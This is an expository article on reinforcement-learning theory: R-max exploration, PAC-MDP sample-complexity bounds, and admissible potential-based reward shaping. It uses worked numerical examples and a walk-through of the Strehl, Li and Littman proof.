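# Admissible shaping potentials and sample-complexity guarantees in model-based exploration

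## Background: exploration, shaping rewards and admissible estimates

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how a program can learn to act well by trial and error. The program, or learner, receives a numerical reward after each action it takes in an environment, and its task is to collect as much reward as it can over the long run. A model-based learner records the rewards and outcomes of each action, uses these statistics to build a model of the environment, and plans with that model. It has no statistics for actions it has not tried, so it needs some assumption about them. The R-max algorithm assumes that untried actions are as good as any action could be, which leads the learner to try them.

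A shaping potential replaces that blanket assumption with a separate estimate for each state. The potential is *admissible* if the estimate is never lower than what the learner could achieve from that state. The proof that R-max makes only a limited number of poor decisions requires that the learner never underestimate the value of untried actions.

### Markov decision processes

The usual model of an environment is a Markov decision process (MDP) with S states and A actions. At each time step the learner sees the current state s, picks an action a, receives a reward, and moves to a next state s′. The average reward R(s,a) and the probability T(s′|s,a) of each next state depend only on s and a. *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Strehl, Li and Littman, 2009), the main analysis of R-max in this setting, assumes that the learner knows S and A in advance but not the rewards or transition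 probabilities, and that all rewards lie between 0 and 1.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its value from a state is the expected sum of all future rewards, with a reward j steps away multiplied by γ^j, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the value. Discounting also keeps endless sums finite. If no reward exceeds 1, no policy can have a value greater than 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9.

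V*(s) stands for the highest value that any policy achieves from s, and Q*(s,a) for the value of taking action a in s and acting optimally from then on. The Bellman equations tie the two together:

Q*(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a) V*(s′), summed over next states s′, and V*(s) = the largest Q*(s,a) over the actions a.

A small environment with γ = 0.9 makes this concrete. It has two states, s and G, and no randomness.

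| State | Action | Reward | Next state | Q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | left | 0.25 | s | 4.3 |
| s | wait | 0 | s | 4.05 |
| s | right | 0 | G | 4.5 |
| G | the only action | 0.95 | s | 5 |

To get the last column, suppose that going right is the best choice in s. Then V*(s) = 0.9 × V*(G), and V*(G) = 0.95 + 0.9 × V*(s). Substituting the second equation into the first gives V*(s) = 0.855 + 0.81 × V*(s), so V*(s) = 0.855/0.19 = 4.5 and V*(G) = 0.95 + 4.05 = 5. Going left once and then acting optimally is worth 0.25 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.3, and waiting once and then acting optimally is worth 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05. Both are less than 4.5, so going right is the best choice in s.

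Going left once therefore reduces the discounted return by only 4.5 − 4.3 = 0.2. A learner that always goes left gets 0.25/(1 − 0.9) = 2.5, a little over half of the 4.5 it could get.

### Why a learner has to try things

Anyone who has the table can read off the best action, but the learner has to fill in the table itself. This is slightly tricky in the example because left gives a reward immediately, while right gives none and its benefit appears only one step later, in G. A learner that tried left first and then kept choosing the action with the highest reward so far would never leave s.

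Grześ and Kudenko (2010), in *PAC-MDP Learning with Knowledge-based Admissible Models*, illustrate the dilemma with a learner that has found a reward of 100 and does not know whether a better one exists. Sticking with that reward (exploitation) may leave a better one undiscovered, but looking further (exploration) may sacrifice a good deal of reward along the way. The dilemma is unavoidable because, as Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) observe in *R-max*, a learner without prior knowledge cannot conclude that an action is good until it has tried the other actions in the same state and compared the outcomes. A reinforcement learner's mistakes also count from the first step, whereas a supervised learner studies a training set before it is tested, a contrast Kakade (2003) draws in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*.

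### R-max

The E3 algorithm, by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh, chooses explicitly between an exploring policy and an exploiting one. Brafman and Tennenholtz later introduced R-max, which explores without making this choice. It always follows the optimal policy for its current model, but that model is partly fictitious. In the original version, every unfamiliar action leads to an imaginary state that gives the maximum reward forever.

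In the discounted version that Strehl and colleagues analyse, the learner counts how often it has tried each state-action pair. A pair is *unknown* until the learner has tried it m times, and *known* afterwards. For a known pair, the learner uses the average reward and next-state frequencies from those m tries. It assigns a high value to each unknown pair; with no prior information, this is Vmax = 1/(1 − γ), the most that any policy could be worth. Whenever a pair becomes known, the learner solves the Bellman equations again with its new estimates. At every step, it takes the action with the highest current value.

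The two-state example is deterministic, so m = 1 is enough. Every pair starts at 10. Suppose the learner breaks ties in the order left, wait, right.

1. It goes left and receives 0.25. Left is now known, and its value drops to 0.25 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.25. The 10 remains in the sum because s still has untried actions.
2. Wait and right both stand at 10, so it waits. The value of waiting drops to 9.
3. It goes right and lands in G. The value of right drops to 0.9 × 10 = 9, since the action in G is still unknown.
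4. It takes the action in G, receives 0.95 and returns to s.

Every pair is now known, so solving the Bellman equations gives the true values in the table, and the learner alternates between right and G from then on.

A learner that follows an optimistic plan either receives as much reward as the plan predicts or reaches state-action pairs that it has not yet tried often enough, where new data can correct the inflated values. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove a version of this claim, in which the policy that is optimal in the fictitious model is either near-optimal in the real one or leads quickly to new information. The second case can occur only finitely many times because there are finitely many pairs to learn about. Optimism in the face of uncertainty was already a common technique, and they offered the proof as its first formal justification.

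### Counting poor steps

Kakade evaluated such a learner by asking at how many states it is exploring when it could be exploiting, and formalized this as the *sample complexity of exploration*. For a tolerance ε > 0, this is the number of time steps t at which the learner's policy, started from the current state s_t, has a value below V*(s_t) − ε. Here "policy" means everything the learner will do from then on, including any further exploration.

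At step 1 of the run above, the learner is about to go left, wait, and then behave optimally, which is worth 0.25 + 0.81 × 4.5 = 3.895, or 0.605 short of the optimal 4.5. At step 2 it is about to wait once and then behave optimally, which is worth 4.05, or 0.45 short. From step 3 on it acts optimally, although it still treats steps 3 and 4 as exploration. The sample complexity is therefore 2 for ε = 0.1 and 1 for ε = 0.5. A learner that goes left forever is 2 short at every step, so its sample complexity is infinite for any ε below 2.

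An algorithm is *PAC-MDP* (probably approximately correct in Markov decision processes) if, for every ε > 0 and every δ between 0 and 1, its sample complexity stays below some polynomial in S, A, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ), with probability at least 1 − δ. The definition allows failure with probability at most δ because, in a random environment, the learner may by chance see m misleading samples. If its computing time and memory also stay polynomial, Strehl and colleagues call the algorithm *efficient* PAC-MDP.

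This definition limits the number of poor steps, but not when they occur or how poor they are. A learner may behave well for a million steps, happen to reach a part of the environment it has never seen, and only then use up its allowed poor steps. A step on which the policy's value falls short by slightly more than ε counts the same as one on which it loses nearly all the achievable value. The guarantee is looser about timing than the older notion of PAC learning from which it takes its name, where all the mistakes must come in an initial learning phase.

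The definition also places no limit on errors smaller than ε. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017) point out in *Unifying PAC and Regret* that, in tasks with fixed-length episodes, an algorithm can satisfy a PAC guarantee while falling short of optimal by more than ε/2 in every episode. Many algorithms make similar persistent errors because they stop learning once they are good enough. R-max, for example, uses only the first m samples of each pair, so its policy never improves once every pair is known.

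The main alternative measure is *regret*, the total reward that the learner loses over a run compared with acting optimally from the start. Regret takes the severity of mistakes into account, but a few large losses can produce the same regret as many small ones. Dann and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee both a finite PAC limit at small ε and an expected regret that grows more slowly than the number of episodes on all problems with one state and two actions. To keep expected regret low on all of these problems, a learner must keep returning to each action indefinitely in case it misjudged it, which a finite PAC limit rules out.

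### Shaping rewards

Plain R-max treats all untried actions alike, but people often have some knowledge of which are better. For example, a maze designer knows roughly how far each square is from the exit. *Shaping* means giving a learner such knowledge as extra rewards for progress.

Careless reward shaping can backfire. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes an experiment in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle rider, rewarding it for driving towards the goal but not punishing it for driving away. The rider went in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point, collecting the bonus each time it headed towards the goal. In Klassen's simplified version, every move costs 1, reaching the goal pays 100, and a move in the right direction earns a bonus of 3. A move forward therefore earns 2 and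 a move back loses 1, so the pair earns 1. Without discounting, the rider can repeat the pair until it has earned far more than 100.

The cure is to charge for the way back. Give each state a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and add to the reward of each step from s to s′ the shaping reward

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

If the potentials along the bicycle's route are 0, 3, 6 and 9, a move forward earns 3 and a move back loses 3, so riding in circles gains nothing. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) notes that this is true of every cycle of states under this formula.

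*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proves that adding the shaping reward does not change which policies are optimal, for any potential Φ. It also proves a converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, any other change to the rewards, except a positive linear transformation, may make a suboptimal policy look optimal in some MDP.

A good potential can make a problem much easier. In the two-state example, we can set Φ to the optimal values, Φ(s) = 4.5 and Φ(G) = 5. The shaped reward is then 0.25 + 0.9 × 4.5 − 4.5 = −0.2 for going left, −0.45 for waiting, and 0 for both going right and the action in G. The best action in s now has the highest immediate reward, so no planning is necessary.

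In tasks that end, shaping can change which policy is optimal. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives the example of a learner that can finish in either of two terminal states. Entering the first gives a reward of 0 and entering the second gives 100, but their potentials are 1000 and 10. From a state with potential 0, the shaped rewards are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the learner prefers the first state for any γ above 10/99. The theorem holds again if the potential is set to zero wherever a run stops.

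### What "admissible" means

Potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged for every potential, even a badly chosen one, but this does not guarantee that a learner with limited experience will find an optimal policy. R-max explores only because untried actions look attractive, so a potential that makes them look unattractive could keep it from finding one. Admissibility, a condition from the study of search, rules this out.

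*A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* (Hart, Nilsson and Raphael, 1968) introduced A*, an algorithm for finding the minimum-cost path through a network. For each node n that it might examine next, A* adds g(n), the cost of the best path found so far from the start to n, to h(n), an estimate of the remaining cost from n to the goal. It then examines the node with the smallest sum. The paper's example of an estimate is the airline distance between two cities, which cannot exceed the distance by road.

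They proved that if h never overestimates the remaining distance, A* finds a shortest route. Suppose the best route is 100 km long and A* has so far found one of 120 km. Some unexamined city lies on the better route, and the distance travelled to that city plus its h is at most 100 km, so A* will examine it before returning the 120 km route. An overestimate could raise that sum above 120 km, and A* would then stop with the longer route. In the 1968 paper, "admissible" describes an algorithm that is sure to find a shortest route. Later writers applied the word to the estimate.

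The inequality reverses for rewards because a cost is a negative reward. If a city is 100 km from the goal by road and 80 km by air, the true value of being there is −100 and the estimate is −80. Underestimating the cost therefore means overestimating the value, so the estimate is optimistic in both cases. A potential Φ is admissible if Φ(s) ≥ V*(s) for every state s. Grześ credits this condition to *Potential-Based Shaping in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Asmuth, Littman and Zinkov, 2008), which adapted shaping to learners such as R-max. Strehl and colleagues state the condition for state-action pairs, requiring U(s,a) ≥ Q*(s,a), where U(s,a) is the initial value that the learner uses until the pair is known.

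Grześ and Kudenko liken default R-max, with its uniform Vmax, to A* with the estimate h = 0, which is always safe and amounts to assuming that the goal might be very close. Hart and colleagues noted that a higher estimate that never exceeds the true cost keeps the guarantee and generally leaves A* with fewer places to examine. The hope in reinforcement learning is that a lower admissible potential will likewise reduce exploration. This matters more for R-max because A* can examine a city on a map, while R-max has to travel there, m times if the outcome is random, and accept whatever rewards it meets on the way.

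In the two-state example, a potential is admissible if Φ(s) is at least 4.5 and Φ(G) is at least 5. A uniform potential of 10 is admissible but carries no information. Estimates for state-action pairs can be lower and still be admissible, down to 4.3 for left and 4.05 for wait.

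## How a potential enters R-max

Ng and colleagues designed potential-based shaping for *model-free* learners, which update their value estimates after every step without building a model of the environment. A shaping reward helps such a learner because it arrives immediately, while a real reward several steps ahead affects earlier estimates only through many small updates. R-max needs this help less because it computes the long-run consequences of an action by planning. Asmuth and colleagues redefined shaping so that one algorithm could benefit from both background knowledge and a model.

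### Why a complete model leaves nothing for shaping to do

Suppose the learner has a complete and correct model of the two-state example. If it plans without shaping, the values of left, wait and right are 4.3, 4.05 and 4.5. With the potentials Φ(s) = 4.5 and Φ(G) = 5, they are −0.2, −0.45 and 0. Every value drops by Φ(s), so the ranking of the actions and the differences between their values stay the same.

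To see why this always happens, take a path of N steps through the states s_0, s_1, …, s_N, and let D be the discounted sum of its ordinary rewards. The shaping reward at step i, discounted back to the start, is

γ^i × (γΦ(s_{i+1}) − Φ(s_i)) = γ^{i+1}Φ(s_{i+1}) − γ^iΦ(s_i).

Over three steps these terms add up to

[γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + [γ²Φ(s_2) − γΦ(s_1)] + [γ³Φ(s_3) − γ²Φ(s_2)].

Each potential in the middle of the path appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and only the two ends survive. For N steps,

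shaped return = D + γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_0).

On an endless path, the term γ^N Φ(s_N) goes to zero as N grows. The other term, −Φ(s_0), is the same for every path that starts in s_0, so it does not affect which path the planner chooses. A planner that solves a complete model exactly therefore picks the same actions with any potential or none.

### What happens when the planned path stops

R-max's model is incomplete for most of its run. When a planned path reaches an unknown action, the model has no next state for it, so the planner assigns the action a fixed value and ends the path there. Grześ describes unknown states as terminal states for the planner. Because the path ends after a finite number of steps, the term γ^N Φ(s_N) stays in the sum.

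Call the fixed value W. The planner credits it N steps into the future, so the total for the path is

D + γ^N (Φ(s_N) + W) − Φ(s_0).

R-max thus treats an unknown action in s_N as if it were worth Φ(s_N) + W. The potentials of the intermediate states on the path cancel, so a potential influences R-max only through states with unknown actions.

The choice of W matters a good deal. The effective value of an unknown action is Φ when W = 0, and Vmax + Φ when W = Vmax, the value that plain R-max would use. For example, a learner might be at a junction with γ = 0.9 and Vmax = 10. One unexplored state, with potential 5, is one step away, and another, with potential 8, is three steps away in the other direction. Neither route gives any reward along the way.

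| Value of an unknown action | Near state | Far state | Learner heads for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vmax, without a potential | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.729 × 10 = 7.29 | near |
| Φ (W = 0) | 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 | 0.729 × 8 = 5.83 | far |
| Vmax + Φ (W = Vmax) | 0.9 × 15 = 13.5 | 0.729 × 18 = 13.12 | near |

Plain R-max goes to the closest unknown state. With W = 0, the potential sends the learner past the nearer state to the one with the higher estimate. Adding Vmax to both estimates reduces their ratio from 8/5 to 18/15. The two extra steps of discounting outweigh this smaller ratio, so the learner goes to the nearer state.

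### The 2008 theorem and a dispute about it

In *Learning Shaping Rewards in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Grzes and Kudenko (2009) report Asmuth and colleagues' theorem that R-max with potential-based shaping is still PAC-MDP if the potential is admissible. This condition fits W = 0, where an unknown action is valued at Φ(s) alone, so Φ(s) must be high enough by itself. Strehl and colleagues also assign the estimate directly to unknown pairs, without adding Vmax. They share an author with the 2008 paper and credit it with introducing admissible estimates into R-max.

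Grześ (2017) disputes the admissibility condition. The paper keeps Vmax at the end of the planned path and adds the shaping rewards to it. Grześ argues that the corresponding 2008 formula contains a term γ^N Vmax by mistake, and that the theorem requires admissibility only because of this mistake. Under this argument, the potential only has to be non-negative at unknown states and zero at known terminal states, and it can take any value at known non-terminal states. Grześ had earlier repeated the admissibility condition as a strict requirement in *Improving Exploration in Reinforcement Learning through Domain Knowledge and Parameter Analysis* (2010).

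The disagreement is probably about W and not about algebra. An additional γ^N Vmax can make admissibility necessary only if it cancels the Vmax that the planner credits at the end of the path, and what remains after the cancellation is Φ(s_N), the case W = 0. Seen this way, the two papers analyse two versions of the algorithm, and both conditions come from one requirement:

Φ(s) + W ≥ V*(s) at every unknown state.

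When W = 0, this condition is admissibility. When W = Vmax, it allows any potential that is at least V*(s) − Vmax at each state s. This bound is never positive, so every non-negative potential satisfies the condition.

The weaker condition has a drawback, however. If Φ is non-negative and W = Vmax, no unknown action is valued less than in plain R-max. The potential can change the order in which the learner explores, but given the same data the learner never stops exploring before plain R-max would. Grześ suggests that a rank order of unknown states is enough to give preference to the promising ones. The junction above is a counterexample of sorts, because the potentials there have the right order and the learner still goes to the less promising state first.

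A designer who wants to keep W = Vmax can recover the tighter version by subtracting Vmax from the potential in every state. The effective value is then Vmax + (Φ − Vmax) = Φ. The two versions already coincide when Vmax is 0, as in a task where every step has a negative reward and reaching the goal gives zero reward. Müller and Kudenko's *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* makes a related point about learners that store Q-values, the estimated values of state-action pairs. How well shaping guides exploration depends on the initial Q-values and the environment's own rewards, and a linear shift of the potential can improve it.

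Grzes and Kudenko keep R-max's optimistic model of unknown pairs and add F(s,s′) to the rewards during planning. This amounts to W = Vmax, although they also ask for an admissible potential. An implementation has to apply F only to transitions the learner has measured. In their description of R-max, every unknown pair leads to the goal in the learner's model. If the planner added a shaping reward to that imaginary step too, the pair would get Vmax + γΦ(goal) − Φ(s). Its effective value would then be Vmax + γΦ(goal) in every state, so the potential would have no influence on where the learner explores.

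### R-max with initial values

The version that Strehl and colleagues analyse needs no shaping rewards. It takes a table of initial values U(s,a), one for each state-action pair, and the planner solves these equations:

- Q(s,a) = R̂(s,a) + γ Σ T̂(s′|s,a) max Q(s′,a′) for each known pair, summed over next states s′, with the maximum over the actions a′;
- Q(s,a) = U(s,a) for each unknown pair.

R̂ and T̂ are the average reward and the next-state frequencies from the first m tries. The learner runs as follows.

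1. Set Q(s,a) to U(s,a) for every pair, and set all counts and reward totals to zero.
2. In the current state, take the action with the highest Q(s,a), and observe the reward and the next state.
3. If the pair is still unknown, add one to its count, add the reward to its total, and record the next state. If the pair is already known, discard the observation.
4. If this try was the pair's m-th, replan by solving the equations again. Otherwise leave every Q-value as it is.
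5. Return to step 2.

The learner therefore replans at most S × A times per run, which is four times in the two-state example. Between replans it follows a fixed policy. Even if the first m − 1 tries of an action all turn out badly, the action's value stays at U(s,a) until the m-th try.

An approximate solution is enough for the planner. Strehl and colleagues use value iteration, which repeatedly recomputes the right-hand sides of the equations. Each sweep through the known pairs multiplies the largest error by at most γ, and ln(1/(ε₁(1 − γ)))/(1 − γ) sweeps, rounded up, bring it below ε₁. For γ = 0.9 and ε₁ = 0.01, that is 70 sweeps. By a result of Singh and Yee that Strehl and colleagues quote, an error of this size in the values can leave the resulting policy up to 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2 below the optimum in the learner's model, so ε₁ has to be considerably smaller than the loss the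 designer will accept.

Setting U(s,a) = Φ(s) gives exactly the shaped learner with W = 0. Subtracting Φ(s) from every Q(s,a) in the equations above changes the values of unknown pairs from Φ(s) to 0 and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of each transition from a known pair. The results are the equations of the shaped problem, which have only one solution when γ is below 1, so the two learners' values always differ by Φ(s). This difference is the same for all actions in a state, so both learners take the same action at every step, provided they break ties in the same way.

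The table of initial values, U(s,a), is more flexible than a potential because it can give each untried action in a state a different value, while a potential assigns only one number to the state.

### The same equivalence in Q-learning

Wiewiora had proved a similar result for model-free learners five years before the 2008 paper. Q-learning, the standard example, keeps a table of Q-values and changes one entry after each step:

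Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α × (r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)).

Here r is the reward just received, and the learning rate α sets how far the entry moves towards the new evidence. Wiewiora compares two such learners, one that starts from a table Q₀ and receives shaping rewards, and one that starts from Q₀ + Φ and receives no shaping rewards.

In the two-state example, let Q₀ be zero everywhere, let α be 0.5, and let the potential be 4.5 at s and 5 at the other state. Both learners go left, receive 0.25 and return to s. The shaped learner's temporal-difference error is 0.25 + (0.9 × 4.5 − 4.5) + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = −0.2. The error for the learner initialised with the potential is 0.25 + 0.9 × 4.5 − 4.5 = −0.2. Both therefore lower their estimate for left by 0.1.

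The proof is by induction. If the two tables have changed by the same amounts so far, the second learner's entries for each state s are still higher by Φ(s). At the next step, its higher estimate of the next state adds γΦ(s′) to the bracket, and its higher current estimate subtracts Φ(s). The sum, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), equals the shaping reward that the first learner receives, so both tables again change by the same amount. This continues as long as both learners see the same experience.

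The learners will also behave alike if their choices depend only on the differences between Q-values within a state. This is true of learners that always take the action with the highest Q-value, those that usually do but sometimes choose at random, and those that use the common "soft-max" rule, which picks actions with probabilities that rise with their Q-values. Wiewiora concludes that a designer with a table of states should start the Q-values at the potential instead of changing the rewards.

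Initializing values at Φ works in R-max only in the form that Strehl and colleagues give it, where the planner holds unknown state-action pairs at their initial values. If value iteration updated every pair, the initialization would have no effect, because value iteration converges to the same answer from any start. In Q-learning, the potential's influence fades a little with each update, whereas in R-max it does not fade until a pair has been tried m times. After that, the potential drops out of the pair's own equation and affects its value only through unknown pairs that can be reached from it.

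Shaping is a choice of initial values, so a bad potential can do the same harm as bad initial values. Wiewiora points out that a learner whose Q-values start below their optimal values may take time exponential in the number of states and actions to find a goal. With optimistic initial values in a deterministic environment, the time is polynomial.

### States where the run really ends

The path formula also explains why shaping can go wrong in tasks that end. In the earlier example of two terminal states with potentials 1000 and 10, the leftover term γΦ(s_N) misleads the learner. With γ = 0.9, it adds 900 to the return for the ending with reward 0, but only 9 to the return for the ending with reward 100.

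It took several attempts to find the right repair. According to Grześ's slides for the 2017 paper, Ng and colleagues had required that actions taken *in* the goal state receive no shaping reward. This does not help, because the goal's potential has already entered the sum on the step into the goal. Grześ's thesis instead set the shaping reward for that last step to zero. This repairs the example, where both endings follow directly from the same state, but the sum now stops one step earlier and leaves the term γ^{N−1}Φ(s_{N−1}). If a separate corridor led to each ending, and the last squares of the corridors had potentials of 1000 and 10, the learner would go wrong again.

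The rule that works sets Φ(s_N) = 0 and keeps the last shaping reward, which is then −Φ(s_{N−1}) and cancels the potential the learner has built up. The same applies when an experimenter cuts off a run after a fixed number of steps. The state where the run stops needs a potential of zero for that run, but it can keep its usual potential in runs that pass through it. Grześ shows that without discounting, giving all goal states the same constant potential C is also harmless if every run reaches one of them. This exception doesn't hold with discounting, because γ^N C depends on when the run ends.

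Shaping relies on a non-zero Φ at unknown states but requires Φ to be zero at terminal states. Both end a path, but an unknown state ends only the plan. When the learner reaches one, it continues and collects real rewards worth up to V*(s_N), which the left-over potential estimates. No rewards follow a terminal state, so zero is the correct estimate. Errors at unknown states are also temporary, because data replace the estimate once the learner has tried an unknown action m times, whereas a bonus for a terminal state stays in the planner's sums permanently.

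If the zero rule also applied to unknown states, even a very informative potential would have no effect, as Grześ notes. With W = Vmax and Φ = 0 at every unknown state, every unknown action has the effective value Vmax, so the learner explores exactly as plain R-max does.

### The first decisions in the two-state example

In the run traced earlier, every pair started at 10, and the value of left fell only to 9.25 after the first try. The next run keeps m = 1 and the same tie-breaking order (left, wait, right) but starts each pair at the optimal value of its state, so the three actions in s begin at Φ(s) = 4.5 and the action in G begins at Φ(G) = 5.

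1. All three actions in s are tied at 4.5, so the learner goes left. The value of left drops to 0.25 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.3.
2. Wait and right are tied at 4.5, so it waits. The value of waiting drops to 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05.
3. Right is now the only action at 4.5. The learner takes it and lands in G, and the value of right remains at 0.9 × 5 = 4.5.
4. It takes the action in G, whose value remains at 0.95 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 5.

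Each value is correct as soon as its state-action pair becomes known, but the learner makes the same four decisions as before. Even a perfect potential gives every untried action in s the same value as the best action there, so the tie-breaking rule determines which one the learner chooses.

The runs differ when ties are broken in the order right, wait, left. The learner first goes right and comes back through G. The next table gives the values it finds when it returns to s, without the shaping offset so that the rows are comparable.

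| Initial values | Right | Wait | Left | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 for every pair | 8.955 | 10 | 10 | wait |
| Φ = V* with W = 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | right |
| Φ = V* with W = Vmax | 12.6 | 14.5 | 14.5 | wait |
| U = Q* for each pair | 4.5 | 4.05 | 4.3 | right |

In the first and third rows, the learner still has to try both wait and left before it settles on going right. In the third row, this is because the additional Vmax cancels the benefit of a perfect potential. In the second row, the learner never tries wait or left, but only because the tie-breaking rule favours right. In the last row, it would never try them under any tie-breaking rule, because their initial values are below 4.5.

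## Why an admissible potential keeps the guarantee

The learner in the last row of that table never tries wait or left, and it acts optimally from the first step. A learner with worse initial values could leave its best action untried and lose reward forever. Strehl and colleagues prove that R-max with admissible initial values avoids this with high probability. The proof also covers the shaped learner with W = 0, because that learner takes the same actions as one that starts from U(s,a) = Φ(s).

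The paper's Theorem 10 gives three conditions under which any learner that always takes the action with the highest current value makes few poor decisions. The paper then shows that R-max meets these conditions.

### The known state-action MDP

R-max plans with a model whose estimates for known pairs are slightly off, because they come from a limited number of samples, and whose values for unknown pairs are guesses. The proof treats these two errors separately by using an intermediate model, the *known state-action MDP* M_K, where K is the set of known pairs.

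| Model | Known pairs | Unknown pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Real environment | true rewards and transitions | true rewards and transitions |
| M_K | true rewards and transitions | worth exactly U(s,a) |
| Learner's model | estimates from m tries | worth exactly U(s,a) |

The learner cannot compute M_K, which exists only for the proof. In it, an unknown action a in state s leads to an imaginary state that the learner can never leave. Every step from then on, including the first, pays (1 − γ)U(s,a), which adds up to

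(1 − γ)U(s,a) × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = U(s,a).

In the two-state example with γ = 0.9 and initial values of 4.5 in s, suppose the learner has tried only left. In M_K, going left gives a reward of 0.25 and returns to s, as it does in reality. Waiting or going right gives a reward of 0.45 per step forever, for a discounted total of 0.45/0.1 = 4.5.

*PAC Reinforcement Learning Bounds for RTDP and Rand-RTDP* (Strehl, Li and Littman, 2006) uses a simpler version that gives the whole value as a single immediate reward and nothing afterwards. The total is the same, but spreading the reward over time keeps every reward in M_K between 0 and 1, as in the real environment.

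### The three conditions

Let V_t(s) be the highest value the learner currently assigns to any action in state s, and let π_t be the policy that always takes the action with that value. For a given ε, the theorem requires the following.

1. Optimism: V_t(s) ≥ V*(s) − ε in every state s.
2. Accuracy: V_t(s) is at most ε above the true value of π_t in M_K.
3. Limited learning: over the whole run, the learner changes its values or takes an unknown action at most ζ times in total.

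The optimism condition compares the learner's values with those in the real environment, and the accuracy condition compares them with those in M_K. A learner that valued everything at 10 forever would be optimistic, but it would fail the accuracy condition as soon as it knew a few state-action pairs with low rewards.

The third condition limits the number of value changes as well as the number of visits to unknown pairs because the proof compares the learner with a fixed policy. Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, explain that the value of a constantly changing policy is hard to track. Mainly for this reason, their algorithm, a relative of R-max, ignores all data after the first m samples of each pair. Computing time aside, it did better in their experiments with a very large or infinite m.

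If all three conditions hold with probability at least 1 − δ, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ the learner's policy is within 4ε of optimal from its current state, except on at most

constant × ζ × (Vmax/ε) × (1/(1 − γ)) × ln(1/(ε(1 − γ))) × ln(1/δ)

time steps. The factor of 4 is harmless, since a designer who wants a tolerance of 0.1 can run the algorithm with ε = 0.025.

### Why the learner either does well or learns something

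The proof looks at the next H steps from the learner's current state, where

H = (1/(1 − γ)) × ln(1/(ε(1 − γ))).

H is long enough that all later rewards together are worth at most ε. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, H rounds up to 47, and later rewards add at most 0.07.

Let p be the probability that, within these H steps, the learner changes one of its values or takes an unknown action. Until either happens, the learner follows π_t through known pairs, where M_K and the real environment are identical, so its rewards are the same as those of π_t in M_K. Afterwards, the learner may receive no reward even though the value in M_K is still high.

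That promised value can be greater than Vmax. Take the two-state example with every initial value, and Vmax itself, set to 5. Once the learner knows the action in G but not all the actions in s, G is worth 0.95 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.45 in M_K, because the path collects a real reward and then an optimistic guess. Strehl and colleagues show that the value never exceeds 2Vmax, so the possible event costs the learner at most 2Vmax × p on average. (Their theorem formally requires every current value to be at most Vmax, which fails at G here, but the argument needs this only for unknown pairs.)

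The value of the learner's actual behaviour can now be bounded step by step:

- It is at least what the learner earns in the next H steps, because rewards are never negative.
- That is at least what π_t earns in H steps in M_K, minus 2Vmax × p.
- Counting the later rewards of π_t as well changes its value in M_K by at most ε.
- By accuracy, the full value of π_t in M_K is at least V_t(s) − ε.
- By optimism, V_t(s) is at least V*(s) − ε.

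Together, these give

value of the learner's policy ≥ V*(s) − 3ε − 2Vmax × p.

If p is below ε/(2Vmax), the last term is less than ε, and the learner is within 4ε of optimal. Otherwise, the learner may be acting poorly, but it has a probability of at least ε/(2Vmax) of changing a value or visiting an unknown pair within H steps. The third condition limits such changes and visits to ζ in total.

The rest of the proof treats each stretch of H steps as a toss of a biased coin. If each toss comes up heads with probability at least ε/(2Vmax), then a number of tosses proportional to ζ × (Vmax/ε) × ln(1/δ) produces ζ heads with probability at least 1 − δ. Counting H steps per toss gives the bound in the theorem. Stretches that start on neighbouring steps overlap, so they are not independent. Strehl and Littman handle this by comparing stretches that start more than H steps apart, where the chance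 of an event in the later stretch depends only on the history up to its start.

The bound is very conservative because it assumes that the learner reaches unknown pairs as rarely as the argument permits and acts poorly all the while. With γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and Vmax = 10, the smallest chance that matters is 0.1/20 = 0.005 per stretch of 47 steps, so one visit to an unknown pair may take 200 stretches on average, or 9,400 steps. In the first run of the two-state example, the learner visited an unknown pair four times. The calculation therefore allows 37,600 steps that are more than 4ε = 0.4 short of optimal, but the run had only two.

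### How many samples make a pair known

The third condition is the easiest to check for R-max. The learner takes unknown actions at most m × S × A times, and its values change only at those times. An informative potential can lower this count by keeping the learner from ever trying some state-action pairs.

For accuracy, m has to be large enough that the learner's model and M_K give every policy nearly the same value. Suppose that the rewards in two models differ by at most α for each pair, and that the absolute differences between their transition probabilities add up to at most β. For example, if the true chances of two next states are 0.5 and 0.5 and the estimates are 0.6 and 0.4, the differences add up to 0.2. Let Δ be the largest difference between the values of one policy in the two models. If no value exceeds Vmax, then

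Δ ≤ α + γβVmax + γΔ.

The first term is the error in the immediate reward. The second is the effect of landing in the wrong states with the wrong frequencies. The third is the error that already exists in the values of the next states, discounted by one step. Moving γΔ to the left-hand side gives

Δ ≤ (α + γβVmax)/(1 − γ).

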